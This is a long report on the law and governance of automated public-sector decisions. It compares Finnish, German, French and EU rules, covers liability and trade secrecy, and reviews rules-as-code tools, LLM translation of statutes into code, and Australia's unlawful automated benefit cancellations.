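A jobseeker can learn a good deal about the safeguards from the deployment decision, but less about her own case. The decision lists the processing rules as a supporting document without setting them out. It names the head of unit who presented it and the director who approved it, but not the people the agency has appointed to handle quality control and errors. Nobody can appeal against the deployment decision, and a jobseeker cannot appeal against an employment statement either. She can ask the employment authority to reconsider the statement, or wait for the benefit decision and challenge that.

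As the agency summarizes the government's bill, "no case-by-case consideration" covers more than matters whose outcome follows unambiguously from the law and the facts. It also covers matters where the law leaves a lot of room for interpretation but the authority has a settled practice of deciding a certain type of case the same way. If Elena's office had always refused hardship payments to students, it might treat those refusals as a type of case and automate them, even though the council had wanted each student's situation considered.

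Heikkonen and colleagues point out that deciding a matter needs no individual judgement also involves discretion, and they call this decision "meta-consideration". The supervisory body, the information management board, chooses when to examine such decisions and has very limited power to issue binding orders, though earlier drafts had given it a larger role. A mistaken classification could therefore become routine without anyone outside the agency noticing.

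Taxpayers and importers also have weaker protection. Since January 2024, a special law has allowed the tax and customs authorities to decide some requests for correction automatically, provided they need no individual consideration. Parliament heard 27 expert opinions on this law and more than 60 on the general one. The field where the Ombudsman had found the problem thus got an exception to one of the main safeguards, after less debate. The sociologist Terhi Esko and the legal scholar Riikka Koulu examined the statements submitted on the general law and report in the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* that citizens' views were conspicuously absent.

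### The German and French limits

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of judgement in applying the law. Unlike Finland's general Act, Germany's is not a sufficient legal basis by itself, so a German housing office would need a separate provision permitting automation. The office also could not automate a decision that depends on "exceptional hardship", whatever its settled practice, if the courts accept that the term leaves it a margin of judgement.

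Section 35a does not specify a technique. Mäntylä and colleagues read it as allowing systems that learn from data, which they consider less predictable than Finnish systems. The practical difference may be small, because where the law leaves only one correct answer, a learned model can at best match a written rule. A learned model could be more useful for establishing facts, such as whether a scanned payslip is genuine.

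France allows administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm, but not one that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The Constitutional Council set this limit on 12 June 2018, when it upheld the law allowing such decisions. It reasoned that an authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled her case. The authority must also disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main characteristics. The person must be able to seek review, and a judge may require the authority to reveal how the algorithm works. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

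These tests can give different results for the same software. Suppose the city trained a model on old applications last year and has not changed it since. The model does not revise its own rules, so it could pass the French test if the city can explain the model's results. It would fail the Finnish test because no person wrote its rules.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also limits automated decisions in all member states. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office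 normally needs legal authorisation, since someone like Elena has no contract with the city and can hardly refuse consent if she needs the money. Finland's law was partly meant to provide this authorisation.

Governments disagreed for years about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. If people can only object, an office without a legal basis can automate these decisions until someone does. The EU Court of Justice ruled in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that Article 22 prohibits them.

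A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy in refusing to tell her how it had weighted her data, and maintained that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would lack the information needed to explain the score, and SCHUFA, which had that information, would not count as having made a decision.

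The ruling partly resolves the difficulty Binns and Veale identified in telling which step in a sequence is the decision. Elena's office holds back payment on every file that scores above 0.70, so it relies completely on the score. On the Court's reasoning, the score could be the decision, and the city would need a law authorising it. However, the case concerned private contracts, and the Court did not specify how often a recipient must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. An office whose staff overrule one score in ten could argue that a person still decides, but that depends on whether the staff's involvement is meaningful.

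### Reform in Britain, the EU and Australia

Britain has relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act changes data protection law but does not give a public authority powers that its own statute withholds, so it does not resolve the Law Commission's doubt about whether an authority may automate a particular statutory function.

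The EU is still debating its own change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and made it easier to claim that automation is necessary for a contract. The EU's data protection authorities called for clarification in a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they wanted the text to keep the prohibition in principle.

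Member states moved in that direction. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the fact that a draft circulated in March appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. An accompanying recital would still relax the contract test, so that a company would not have to show that automation was the only way to reach the decision.

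The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies. The contract test would make little difference to benefits offices, but the prohibition matters to them because it keeps the burden of finding an exception on the authority.

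Australia has considered replacing its scheme-by-scheme approach. A royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery programme, recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. For now, a system that makes decisions itself needs express legislative authority. A general law could set common safeguards, but if it also gave every agency a blanket power to automate, Parliament would lose the chance to consider whether a particular scheme is suitable for automation.

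### The problem of many hands

Legal authority determines whether software may make a decision, but not who must answer for a wrong one. Automation worsens what Bovens called the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a decision. It does so by adding contributors from outside the organisation, most of whom have no relationship with the citizen.

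| Actor | Part in Elena's refusal | To whom it normally answers |
|---|---|---|
| **City council (legislator)** | Set the income limit and allowed automation | Voters, and courts that review the regulation |
| **Housing office (agency)** | Chose the tax register as its source and bought the system | Tribunals, ombudsmen and auditors |
| **Caseworker (official)** | Signed the refusal | Superiors and, in some countries, criminal courts |
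| **Contractor** | Programmed the income test | The housing office, under a contract |
| **Model supplier** | Trained the model that produced the risk score | The contractor or the office, under a licence, and regulators |

Elena can take the housing office to a tribunal, but she has no contract with the companies and no practical way to question them. The simplest arrangement is to make the office answer to her for the whole workflow and let it recover its losses from the contractor. She then has one opponent and does not need to know who wrote the code. But an office can accept responsibility in this sense without being able to explain the error, like the personnel officer Loi and Spielkamp imagined.

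Finland's constitution makes each official personally liable for acts in office, under both criminal and civil law. Mäntylä and colleagues describe two attempts to fit automation into this system. The immigration service proposed to make the manager of its automated services liable, but parliament's Constitutional Law Committee called the solution formal and artificial. The tax administration assigned liability to "process owners", which the Ombudsman also found inadequate. Both agencies had named someone to hold liable, whether or not that person could have prevented the error.

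The 2023 legislation assigns liability by task. An agency must document who prepares the rules, who approves them and who checks the results, so that each person knows in advance what they are responsible for. Employees who are not civil servants bear the same criminal liability as civil servants when they carry out these tasks. This closes a gap in liability, because many people who develop and maintain public systems are not civil servants.

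Documentation helps more when one person has neglected a task than when everyone did what the document required. In Elena's case, an official might have written a lawful rule that refers to current income, a programmer might have used the latest figure in the register, and a tester might have confirmed the calculation was correct. The error arose because nobody had to ask how old that figure was. Heikkonen and colleagues note that Finnish law on official liability recognises neither joint liability nor liability of the administration as a whole, so a court may find no one to hold responsible for such a failure.

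Personal liability can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. In aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 addresses this by generally protecting staff who report safety problems, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. A housing office would benefit from a similar rule, because the caseworkers who notice outdated income figures are also the people who signed the refusals. Protecting them would be acceptable only if the office had to correct the decisions and compensate the applicants, since otherwise nobody would answer for the mistakes.

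### Contractors and trade secrecy

An office can answer for its contractor's work only if it can find out what the contractor did. A contract may let the office use a system but not see the source code, test results or training data. The contract may also forbid the office to share what it knows. If the tribunal then asks why Elena scored 0.81, the office can truthfully reply that it does not know or is not allowed to say.

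The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a private company's software and could dismiss those with low scores. The company treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not verify the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. He did not order the company to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the public body from using it for such decisions. The public body, rather than the company, then bears the consequences of choosing a product it could not explain.

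European law can also require limited disclosure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that the credit agency could not refuse her an explanation merely by invoking trade secrecy. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which can examine it without making it public, weigh the interests and decide how much she may see. This procedure cannot work if an agency never received the information from its supplier.

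To prevent this, the office needs to secure a contractual right, before it signs, to inspect the system, receive its rules and test results, and disclose them to courts and auditors, including after the contract ends. Finland's law strengthens the office's position, because an authority that must document its processing rules and prove them lawful can't accept a product whose rules it may not see. A large supplier of AI models may still refuse to negotiate with a single city. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses part of this by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This helps the office use a score sensibly, but doesn't by itself make the supplier accountable to Elena.

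### Should only fixed rules decide?

The case for allowing only predefined rules rests largely on this need to trace responsibility. In Heikkonen and colleagues' explanation of the Finnish restriction, officials know how the system is built because they derived its rules from statute, and how it works because they had to document it. A lawyer can also compare each rule with the statute before the system issues its first decision. With a learned model, the office can measure how often the results are wrong, but it has no written conditions to compare with the law.

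Supporters also argue that rules treat like cases alike. This argument is weaker because a model that no longer changes also gives the same output for the same input. Rules can also be obscure. The Dutch benefit and tax programs followed fixed rules, yet the agencies' own experts could not isolate them. The restriction is useful mainly when combined with the duty to document.

Critics object that Finland's restriction keeps out useful AI. A model might detect that people in Elena's trade often change jobs in the spring and flag her income record as probably out of date, which a fixed comparison would miss. Finnish law does allow machine learning to assist an official who then decides. The objection is stronger if a model makes fewer mistakes than officials and fixed rules together, because the restriction then leads to wrong refusals that the model would have avoided. One answer is to treat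 approvals and refusals differently. Finland already drops its remedy requirement when software grants a request, and a legislature could go further and let a well-tested model approve applications but never refuse them. It would have to accept some mistaken payments and check that applicants the model didn't approve weren't waiting much longer than the others.

The more serious objection is that the restriction leaves some systems unregulated. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software may prepare a draft decision that an official checks and finalises. PRH explains that this is not automated decision-making under the Act. The requirements for a deployment decision, published information and assigned responsibilities therefore do not apply. An agency could avoid them by having an official sign each decision, even if the official has two minutes for each file. The result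 would be the screen-level office that Bovens and Zouridis suspected was the worst arrangement.

Defenders can reply that the official still has the ordinary duties to hear the applicant, consider the relevant facts and give reasons. SCHUFA provides another safeguard. If officials almost always follow a learned score, the score may count as a solely automated decision, which Finland's general law can't authorise because it covers only predefined rules. But this safeguard depends on someone discovering the practice and bringing a case, and few applicants would know that a score exists without a published deployment decision.

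Finland's law combines the ban on letting learned models decide alone with the duties to document, publish and assign responsibility. A legislature could close the gap by separating them, keeping the ban and extending the duties to any automated step that can change the outcome. In Elena's office, the duties would cover the risk score, the register lookup and the prepared refusal, but not the program that sorts incoming e-mail.

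## Turning law into rules that software can run

If an agency may automate decisions only under predefined rules, as in Finland, someone has to write those rules. Practitioners call expressing legislation in a form that a computer can execute "rules as code". In Elena's city, the office has to code both the arithmetic behind her 125 euros a month and the procedure, including when it must ask her for evidence, how long she has to reply and what happens if she doesn't. Elena can check the figure if the arithmetic is wrong, but a mistake in the procedure can take away her chance to point out that the figure is wrong.

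### Flow charts and declarative models

*Lawmaps* (McLachlan, Kyrimi and colleagues, 2020) presents flow charts for property sales and for part of a British statute on tenancies. In each chart, arrows lead from an entry point through activities and decision points to an exit. Notes beside the steps cite the relevant section or judgment, so an adviser could trace an outcome back to the law.

However, a flow chart allows only the routes its designer drew. Elena might send a payslip before anyone asks for it, or request more time while a caseworker is still reading her lease. If the designer did not foresee this, the workflow engine cannot process what she has done. Even five steps that can happen in any order allow 120 sequences. Standard notations have shorthand for parallel steps, but events that can interrupt a case at any moment soon make the chart hard to read.

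A declarative model specifies only what must and must not happen, and allows everything else. For the housing office, it might forbid a refusal before the applicant has had a chance to comment, and require an answer to every request for review. Elena could then send her payslip whenever she liked. Back, Slaats and colleagues (2020) argue in *DisCoveR* that this approach suits government casework because the rules change often and people with serious problems need individual treatment. One of them works for the company that sells software for the approach, but the argument fits administrative law, which often leaves the order of steps open.

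### Dynamic Condition Response graphs

Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs are a declarative notation that researchers in Denmark developed for such processes. A graph consists of activities, such as "decide deadline", each with a role that determines who may carry it out. Four kinds of relation connect the activities:

- **Condition:** one activity must happen before another can.
- **Response:** once one activity has happened, another becomes obligatory, sometimes by a set date.
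- **Exclusion:** one activity removes another from the case, so that nobody can carry it out and the other rules ignore it.
- **Inclusion:** one activity brings an excluded activity back into the case.

The graph also has a marking, which records the state of a particular case. Back and colleagues define it as three sets of activities: those that have already happened (Ex), those that are pending, or obligatory in the future (Pe), and those that are currently included (In). An activity can happen only if it is in In and each of its conditions is either in Ex or outside In. The case can end when

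Pe ∩ In = ∅,

which means that no included activity is still pending. A caseworker who opens the file can see what has happened, what she may do next and what she still owes the applicant.

### The Danish study grant

Danish students with disabilities can apply for a supplementary grant, and caseworkers handle the applications under a 21-page guideline. In *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) turned two subsections of the guideline into a DCR graph with five activities. The caseworker can ask for additional medical information and set a deadline. The applicant can send the information or ask for an extension. The software carries out the fifth activity, the expiry of the deadline, which starts out excluded.

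| Latest event | What the applicant can do | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Case manager asks for medical information** | Send it | Case manager must decide a deadline |
| **Case manager decides the deadline** | Send the information or ask for an extension | Applicant must send the information; the deadline will expire on the chosen date |
| **Applicant asks for an extension** | Send the information or ask again | Applicant must still send the information; case manager must decide the deadline again |
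| **Deadline expires without a reply** | Neither | Nothing in this part of the case |

A request for an extension cancels the expiry until the case manager sets the deadline again, although she may choose the same date. If the student does nothing, the software records the expiry on the day of the deadline, which excludes both of the student's activities. The agency then decides on the information it has, which often means a rejection.

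A student who does not reply will therefore probably lose the grant. This follows from a passage on page 14 of the guideline, where an applicant could easily miss it. It is much harder to miss in the graph, because anyone who simulates not replying will see both options disappear.

The formal rules also reveal two details that a reader of the guideline might miss. Sending the medical information was obligatory, but the software ignores excluded activities, so after the deadline it no longer counts the information as outstanding. This part of the file then looks complete even though it lacks the evidence most likely to help the student. The graph also sets a deadline for the student's reply but none for the case manager's duty to decide on an extension.

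A student would not learn any of this unless the agency told her. Rejection is not one of the five activities, so someone would have to add the warning to the letter that requests the information.

By 2020, two commercial case-management products included an engine that runs DCR graphs. According to Back and colleagues, Danish municipalities used one for building permits and other tasks, and more than 70 per cent of central government institutions used the other. These figures measure use of the products, not how many procedures ran on graphs. The researchers hoped that institutions would eventually maintain the rules themselves instead of relying on vendors. That would leave fewer outside contributors to question after a mistake. The size of the graphs is an obstacle. Chalkidis and colleagues report that graphs become hard to understand beyond 20 to 30 activities, and two subsections of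 one guideline already needed five.

### Blocking a step or recording a violation

A DCR engine blocks an activity until its conditions are met. This could protect Elena from a refusal without a hearing, but it could also stop a caseworker from paying her in a situation the designers had not foreseen. eFLINT, a language for specifying legal norms, handles this conflict differently. *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a case-management tool built with eFLINT for remission, which releases people with low incomes and little capital from paying Dutch municipal taxes.

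The eFLINT model contains facts, duties and actions. For example, an official may grant remission if the applicant's income does not exceed a limit. The tool shows her a blue button for an action that the rules currently allow and a red button for one they do not. She can still press the red button and confirm her choice, but the tool then raises a violation. She can also enter "unknown" for a yes-or-no fact, so she does not have to treat missing evidence as a "no".

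If software lets officials override a rule and records each override, officials can handle cases that the rule fits badly, and supervisors can review their decisions. But an official can override a rule to an applicant's disadvantage as easily as in her favour. A housing office could have its software block any refusal made without a hearing, but allow and record payments outside the coded rules.

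The eFLINT tool is still in development. In earlier interviews with seven people at four organisations, most of them wanted each case linked to the relevant legal sources, which the tool does not yet do. It also cannot yet enforce a rule that two officials must approve an action. Steketee and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations are not always understandable.

The Dutch tax authority developed its own language, RegelSpraak, to keep up with frequent changes in tax law. RegelSpraak reads much like ordinary Dutch but follows fixed patterns, so lawyers can read the rules and a computer can run them. A rule for Elena's city might read: "A household's allowance is half the amount by which its rent exceeds 30 per cent of its income." Such rules are much easier to understand than the tax authority's older programs. But RegelSpraak can describe only calculations, and not powers, rights or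 duties. It could express how the city arrives at 125 euros, but the office would need something like eFLINT or a DCR graph to express Elena's right to comment first.

### A chatbot that leaves the decision to the rules

Most applicants will never read coded rules, and many find official forms hard to fill in. Chalkidis and colleagues propose a hybrid design in which a language model only converses with applicants, while a DCR graph controls the questions and determines the outcome. They consider it unsafe for legal decisions to have a language model write answers from retrieved passages of official documents, because the model may go beyond those passages, and nothing guarantees that it applied the legal conditions correctly.

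The conversation proceeds in a loop:

1. The DCR engine selects a question, preferably one that the user must answer and can answer now.
2. The user picks an option or types a reply in her own words.
3. The language model converts a typed reply into a value that the question accepts, such as a date or "no".
4. The software checks that the value is of the right type, and the engine then updates the case.
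5. If the reply seems to answer other questions too, the software asks the user to confirm each of those answers.

The loop ends when no obligations are pending, and the engine supplies the conclusion. The prototype covers an 11-page Danish guideline from the Covid-19 pandemic on what to do after contact with an infected person. When the chatbot asks whether the user lives with the infected person, the user can reply that it is her neighbour, and the language model converts this to "no".

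The main remaining risk is that the model misreads a reply. Suppose a housing chatbot asked Elena how many jobs she has, and she wrote that she had two until the spring. If the model recorded "2", the type check would accept it and the engine would apply the rules correctly to the wrong number. The model gives no confidence score that could flag a doubtful reading. The prototype displays the model's interpretation below each answer, with a button for changing it, but the user has to notice the mistake.

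So far, the researchers have shown only that the design can run. They report no measurements of how often the model misreads people, whether users understand the conclusions, or whether the coded rules match the guideline. In the study-grant project, which is still under way, they plan to test the chatbot on invented cases that caseworkers have reviewed, because privacy and legal considerations rule out using real conversations. They will postpone trials with caseworkers at work until the chatbot is reliable enough. The design currently guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the coded rules and the recorded answers.

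Chalkidis and colleagues also suggest that a municipality cannot reasonably be accountable for a chatbot's answer if it never received valid legal reasoning for that answer. That standard would reward municipalities for buying systems they do not understand. The Houston judge's reasoning about teacher ratings is a better guide. A public body that cannot explain a system should stop using it for such decisions.

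### Language models as translators of law

In the hybrid design, someone still has to code the rules, which is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. At that rate, the Danish study-grant guideline would take about a week. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can draft the code for people to check and ordinary software to run.

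Experiments with American taxes show why it helps to translate rules into code before applying them. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), leading language models that calculated tax returns directly got fewer than a third right. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme improved results by writing the rules as logic programs in advance and leaving the calculation to a solver.

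Newer models calculate taxes better, but having them write a program to do it can still be more accurate. In *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 got 38 per cent of returns right on its own and 66 per cent with web search. A program it wrote in a single pass from the 2025 tax forms and instructions got 95 per cent right, while Claude Opus 5.5's equivalent got only 52.5 per cent. The researchers then ran the programs on sample returns and had the models rewrite the code for each line of the form that came out wrong. On separate returns written by accountants, GPT-6's repaired program scored 100 per cent and Opus 5.5's scored 85 per cent.

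Tax forms are an easy test because their drafters have already turned the statute into numbered lines with instructions for ordinary taxpayers. Despite the perfect score, an unusual household could fall into an untested branch of the program, because the accountants' returns exercised only about 73 per cent of the branches. The program used for comparison may also be wrong. When Han and colleagues compared 50 lines of Opus 5.5's version with a reference program, seven differed. Six were the model's mistakes, but in the seventh the reference program used 400,000 dollars for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions specified 200,000.

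Language models have done worse with legal text. The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit, for example for a wind turbine. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) used GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, to recreate 95 of the website's decision models from the legal articles behind them. He could test 58 of the generated versions on every combination of inputs. When he also specified the inputs and outputs, the generated versions agreed with the official ones on 51 to 53 per cent of combinations on average. In the best of five attempts, a third matched on every combination.

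These averages do not estimate how many applicants would get a wrong answer, because Graus counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones. His wind-turbine example is more useful to an office that has to check such code. In that example, one generated model had almost the same structure as the official one but gave the same result for only 30 per cent of combinations. A lawyer who compared the two diagrams might well have approved the generated model.

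Other experiments also found substantial error rates:

- Horner and colleagues tested older models on an Australian consumer-protection code for telecommunications. The best results fully reproduced 69 per cent of the rules that experts had written. Some of the models' additional rules were valid but counted as errors because the experts had left them out.
- In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a Claude model's code for legal reasoning contained no invalid programs after a repair step, but it classified 25.5 per cent of cases wrongly.
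- *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes model-written code for American tax law as a usable starting point, though with many errors and a strong dependence on how the researchers worded their requests.

A program that runs without errors may still misstate the law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language for legislation. A reported 88.8 per cent of the code had valid syntax, but this figure does not measure how much of it was legally correct. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) similarly concludes that, across the field, software can apply rules reliably, but writing rules that are faithful to the law remains the bottleneck.

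Accuracy scores depend on who wrote the answers that the rules are checked against. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examined this with the rules on whether a Korean company counts as small or medium-sized. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received the relevant provisions, the rules it wrote agreed with Bae's own coded reading in 98.9 per cent of 10,901 cases. They agreed with the status that the companies had disclosed in only 89.0 per cent, and Bae's version did so in 89.1 per cent.

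Legal error explains only part of the gap. In a sample of 60 disagreements, Bae linked about a third to ownership tests that the coded version omitted and about a quarter to events before the data began. Companies may also misreport their status. But the comparison shows that a model can score almost perfectly when the expected answers are based on the same reading of the law as the model. If one lawyer in Elena's city wrote both the rules and the expected answers, the tests would pass even if that lawyer had misunderstood the regulation. Past tribunal decisions would be a more independent check.

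### Whose reading of the law?

A shared reading of the law is a strength of rules as code, but it is also the basis of the main objection. Law is often vague, while a program needs one definite meaning. Suppose the housing regulation does not specify whether "income" means last month's earnings, the latest figure in the tax register or the average over a year. A programmer who chooses the register figure makes housing policy that the city council never voted on. Bae recounts that Merigoux and colleagues (2023) found such "micro-choices" when they studied the coding of housing benefits.

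Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, measured how often choices made in turning law into rules change outcomes. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law, including Article 22 of the GDPR, into trees of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then searched for facts on which two trees for the same provision gave different results. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half disagreed in at least some situations.

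In one scenario, police used a system that sorts people by race from their facial geometry. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited this use and four allowed it. The European Commission and civil society groups also disagree about how to read that clause. An agency that adopted one version would therefore have taken a side in that dispute, perhaps without knowing it. Other differences between the versions were mistakes. The models had only the text of the provision, not the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult.

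People also code the same law differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently coded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and only about 3 per cent of their rules matched in meaning.

Defenders of rules as code can fairly reply that coding did not create the ambiguity, since a caseworker with a paper file also has to decide what "income" means. But a tribunal can correct one caseworker's interpretation before it spreads, while a program applies one interpretation to everyone from the first day. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody outside the office can see which interpretation the program uses.

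Publishing the rules partly solves this. The Dutch government publishes the models behind its permit website, which let Graus run them himself, and links them to the relevant legal articles. A tenants' association could run a housing program's published rules and discover that they leave out recent job losses. The links would help a tribunal find the provision the programmer was interpreting, but wouldn't show that it could be read differently. The office should therefore also record which readings it rejected and why.

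Joint drafting by lawyers and programmers can expose some of those alternatives. In the Australian experiment, the coders first agreed on a common set of terms and then worked separately again. The share of rules that matched in meaning rose to between 26 and 53 per cent, a large improvement, but the coders still disagreed about roughly half the rules or more. Even where a team agrees, its members could all be making the same mistake, and neither lawyers nor programmers have the council's authority to make policy.

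Vernie and Grabmair's method could help involve the council. It uses a language model to turn each disagreement between two coded versions of a rule into a short story about invented people. The housing office could ask the council, for example, whether a tenant qualifies if she lost her second job in the spring but the tax register still shows the wages. Councillors could answer without reading code, and the body with the power to make the rule would choose its meaning. The method would miss any mistake that both versions shared.

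*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. In Germany, for example, hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures to remain entitled to perform them, but insurers' decisions also depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". In the data that Bae examined, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program that applied only the threshold could not have reproduced those decisions.

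Elena's office could likewise send every claim of "exceptional hardship" to a caseworker. Words that look precise, such as "income", are harder to deal with. The program already has a figure for her income, so nobody would think to send her file to a caseworker because of that word.

Even when an office knows that a legal question is open, individual caseworkers may be the wrong people to settle it. A Korean amendment let some companies keep their small-business status until March 2018, but it is unclear whether they could then claim a further three years, and Bae found no court or ministry decision that settled this. Where the two readings led to different results, companies' disclosures fitted the stricter one in 130 of 189 cases, but common practice doesn't establish what the rule means. If a housing office sent such a question to 20 caseworkers, tenants in the same position could receive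 different answers. It would be fairer to take one case to a tribunal, or ask the council to clarify the rule, and pay the other tenants in the meantime.

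## Keeping the software in step with the law

A program that matches the law when an office starts using it can become unlawful later if the legislature amends the statute and nobody updates the program. In Australia, software that penalised unemployed people kept applying a rule for more than two years after Parliament had replaced it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) uses the responsible agencies' answers and e-mails to reconstruct how this happened.

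### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It applies to people who must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, in return for income support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on penalties. Contractors called employment services providers set most people's tasks and report missed ones.

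Everyone starts in the Green Zone. The process then has four stages:

1. A person who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit and enters the Warning Zone. Six months of meeting every requirement takes her back to the Green Zone.
2. After the third demerit, her provider interviews her to check whether the tasks suit her and whether something is preventing her from doing them. If she is not capable of them, she returns to the Green Zone.
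3. After the fifth demerit, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds her capable, she enters the Penalty Zone.
4. For each further failure, a Services Australia official decides whether she had a reasonable excuse. Without one, the first failure costs her a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third leads to cancellation. She then goes four weeks without payment and has to apply again.

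A person leaves the Penalty Zone after three months of full compliance. In 2025 the payment was usually between $715 and $837 a fortnight, below one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult, $978. Few recipients could therefore have had enough savings to cover four weeks.

People took part at several points in this process, but once the official recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment automatically. This followed the law at the time. Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 provided that the Secretary (the head of the department) "must" impose the penalty in these circumstances, so the official had nothing left to decide.

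### From "must" to "may"

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". From then on, an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

The change is easy to write as a formula. Let *F* mean that the person has persistently failed to meet her obligations, *E* that she has a reasonable excuse, and *D* that an official has decided that cancellation is appropriate. The conditions for cancellation were

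before: *F* and not *E*
after: *F* and not *E* and *D*

The software kept applying the first line. The officials did not consider *D* either, and according to The Saturday Paper (2025), nobody had told them about the new power.

The agencies had made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, by the time the Secretary paused them on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations contrary to law. Its second report on the scheme, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), adds that 46 per cent of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of the employment service's users. An official who had considered each person's circumstances might still have cancelled many of these payments, but nobody can say how many.

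Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. That uncertainty does not help the agencies here, because neither an official nor the program exercised the discretion.

### How drafting, consultation and testing missed the change

DEWR maintains that it never meant the amendment to change how the scheme worked. Services Australia already restored some payments immediately if it accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation, and the new wording was meant to give that practice better legal support. The explanatory memorandum reflected the same intention. The Ombudsman responds that the words Parliament enacted created a broad discretion, regardless of what the department expected.

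The misunderstanding began inside DEWR. Its policy team knew the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed the legal team knew too. The legal team assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and gave no advice on how it would affect automated cancellations. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

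Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021, almost a year before the amendment took effect, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After they met, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. This reply explained the bill's purpose but didn't address the wording Services Australia had asked about. The bill entered Parliament a month later. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself that nothing needed to change.

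Quality assurance was unlikely to catch the error afterwards. DEWR tested new software releases against its own business rules, which still reflected the old law, so the code matched the rules. Services Australia had a system for identifying decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff believed automatic cancellation was lawful and had no reason to flag it. DEWR formally checked how Services Australia applied penalties only through case studies on request.

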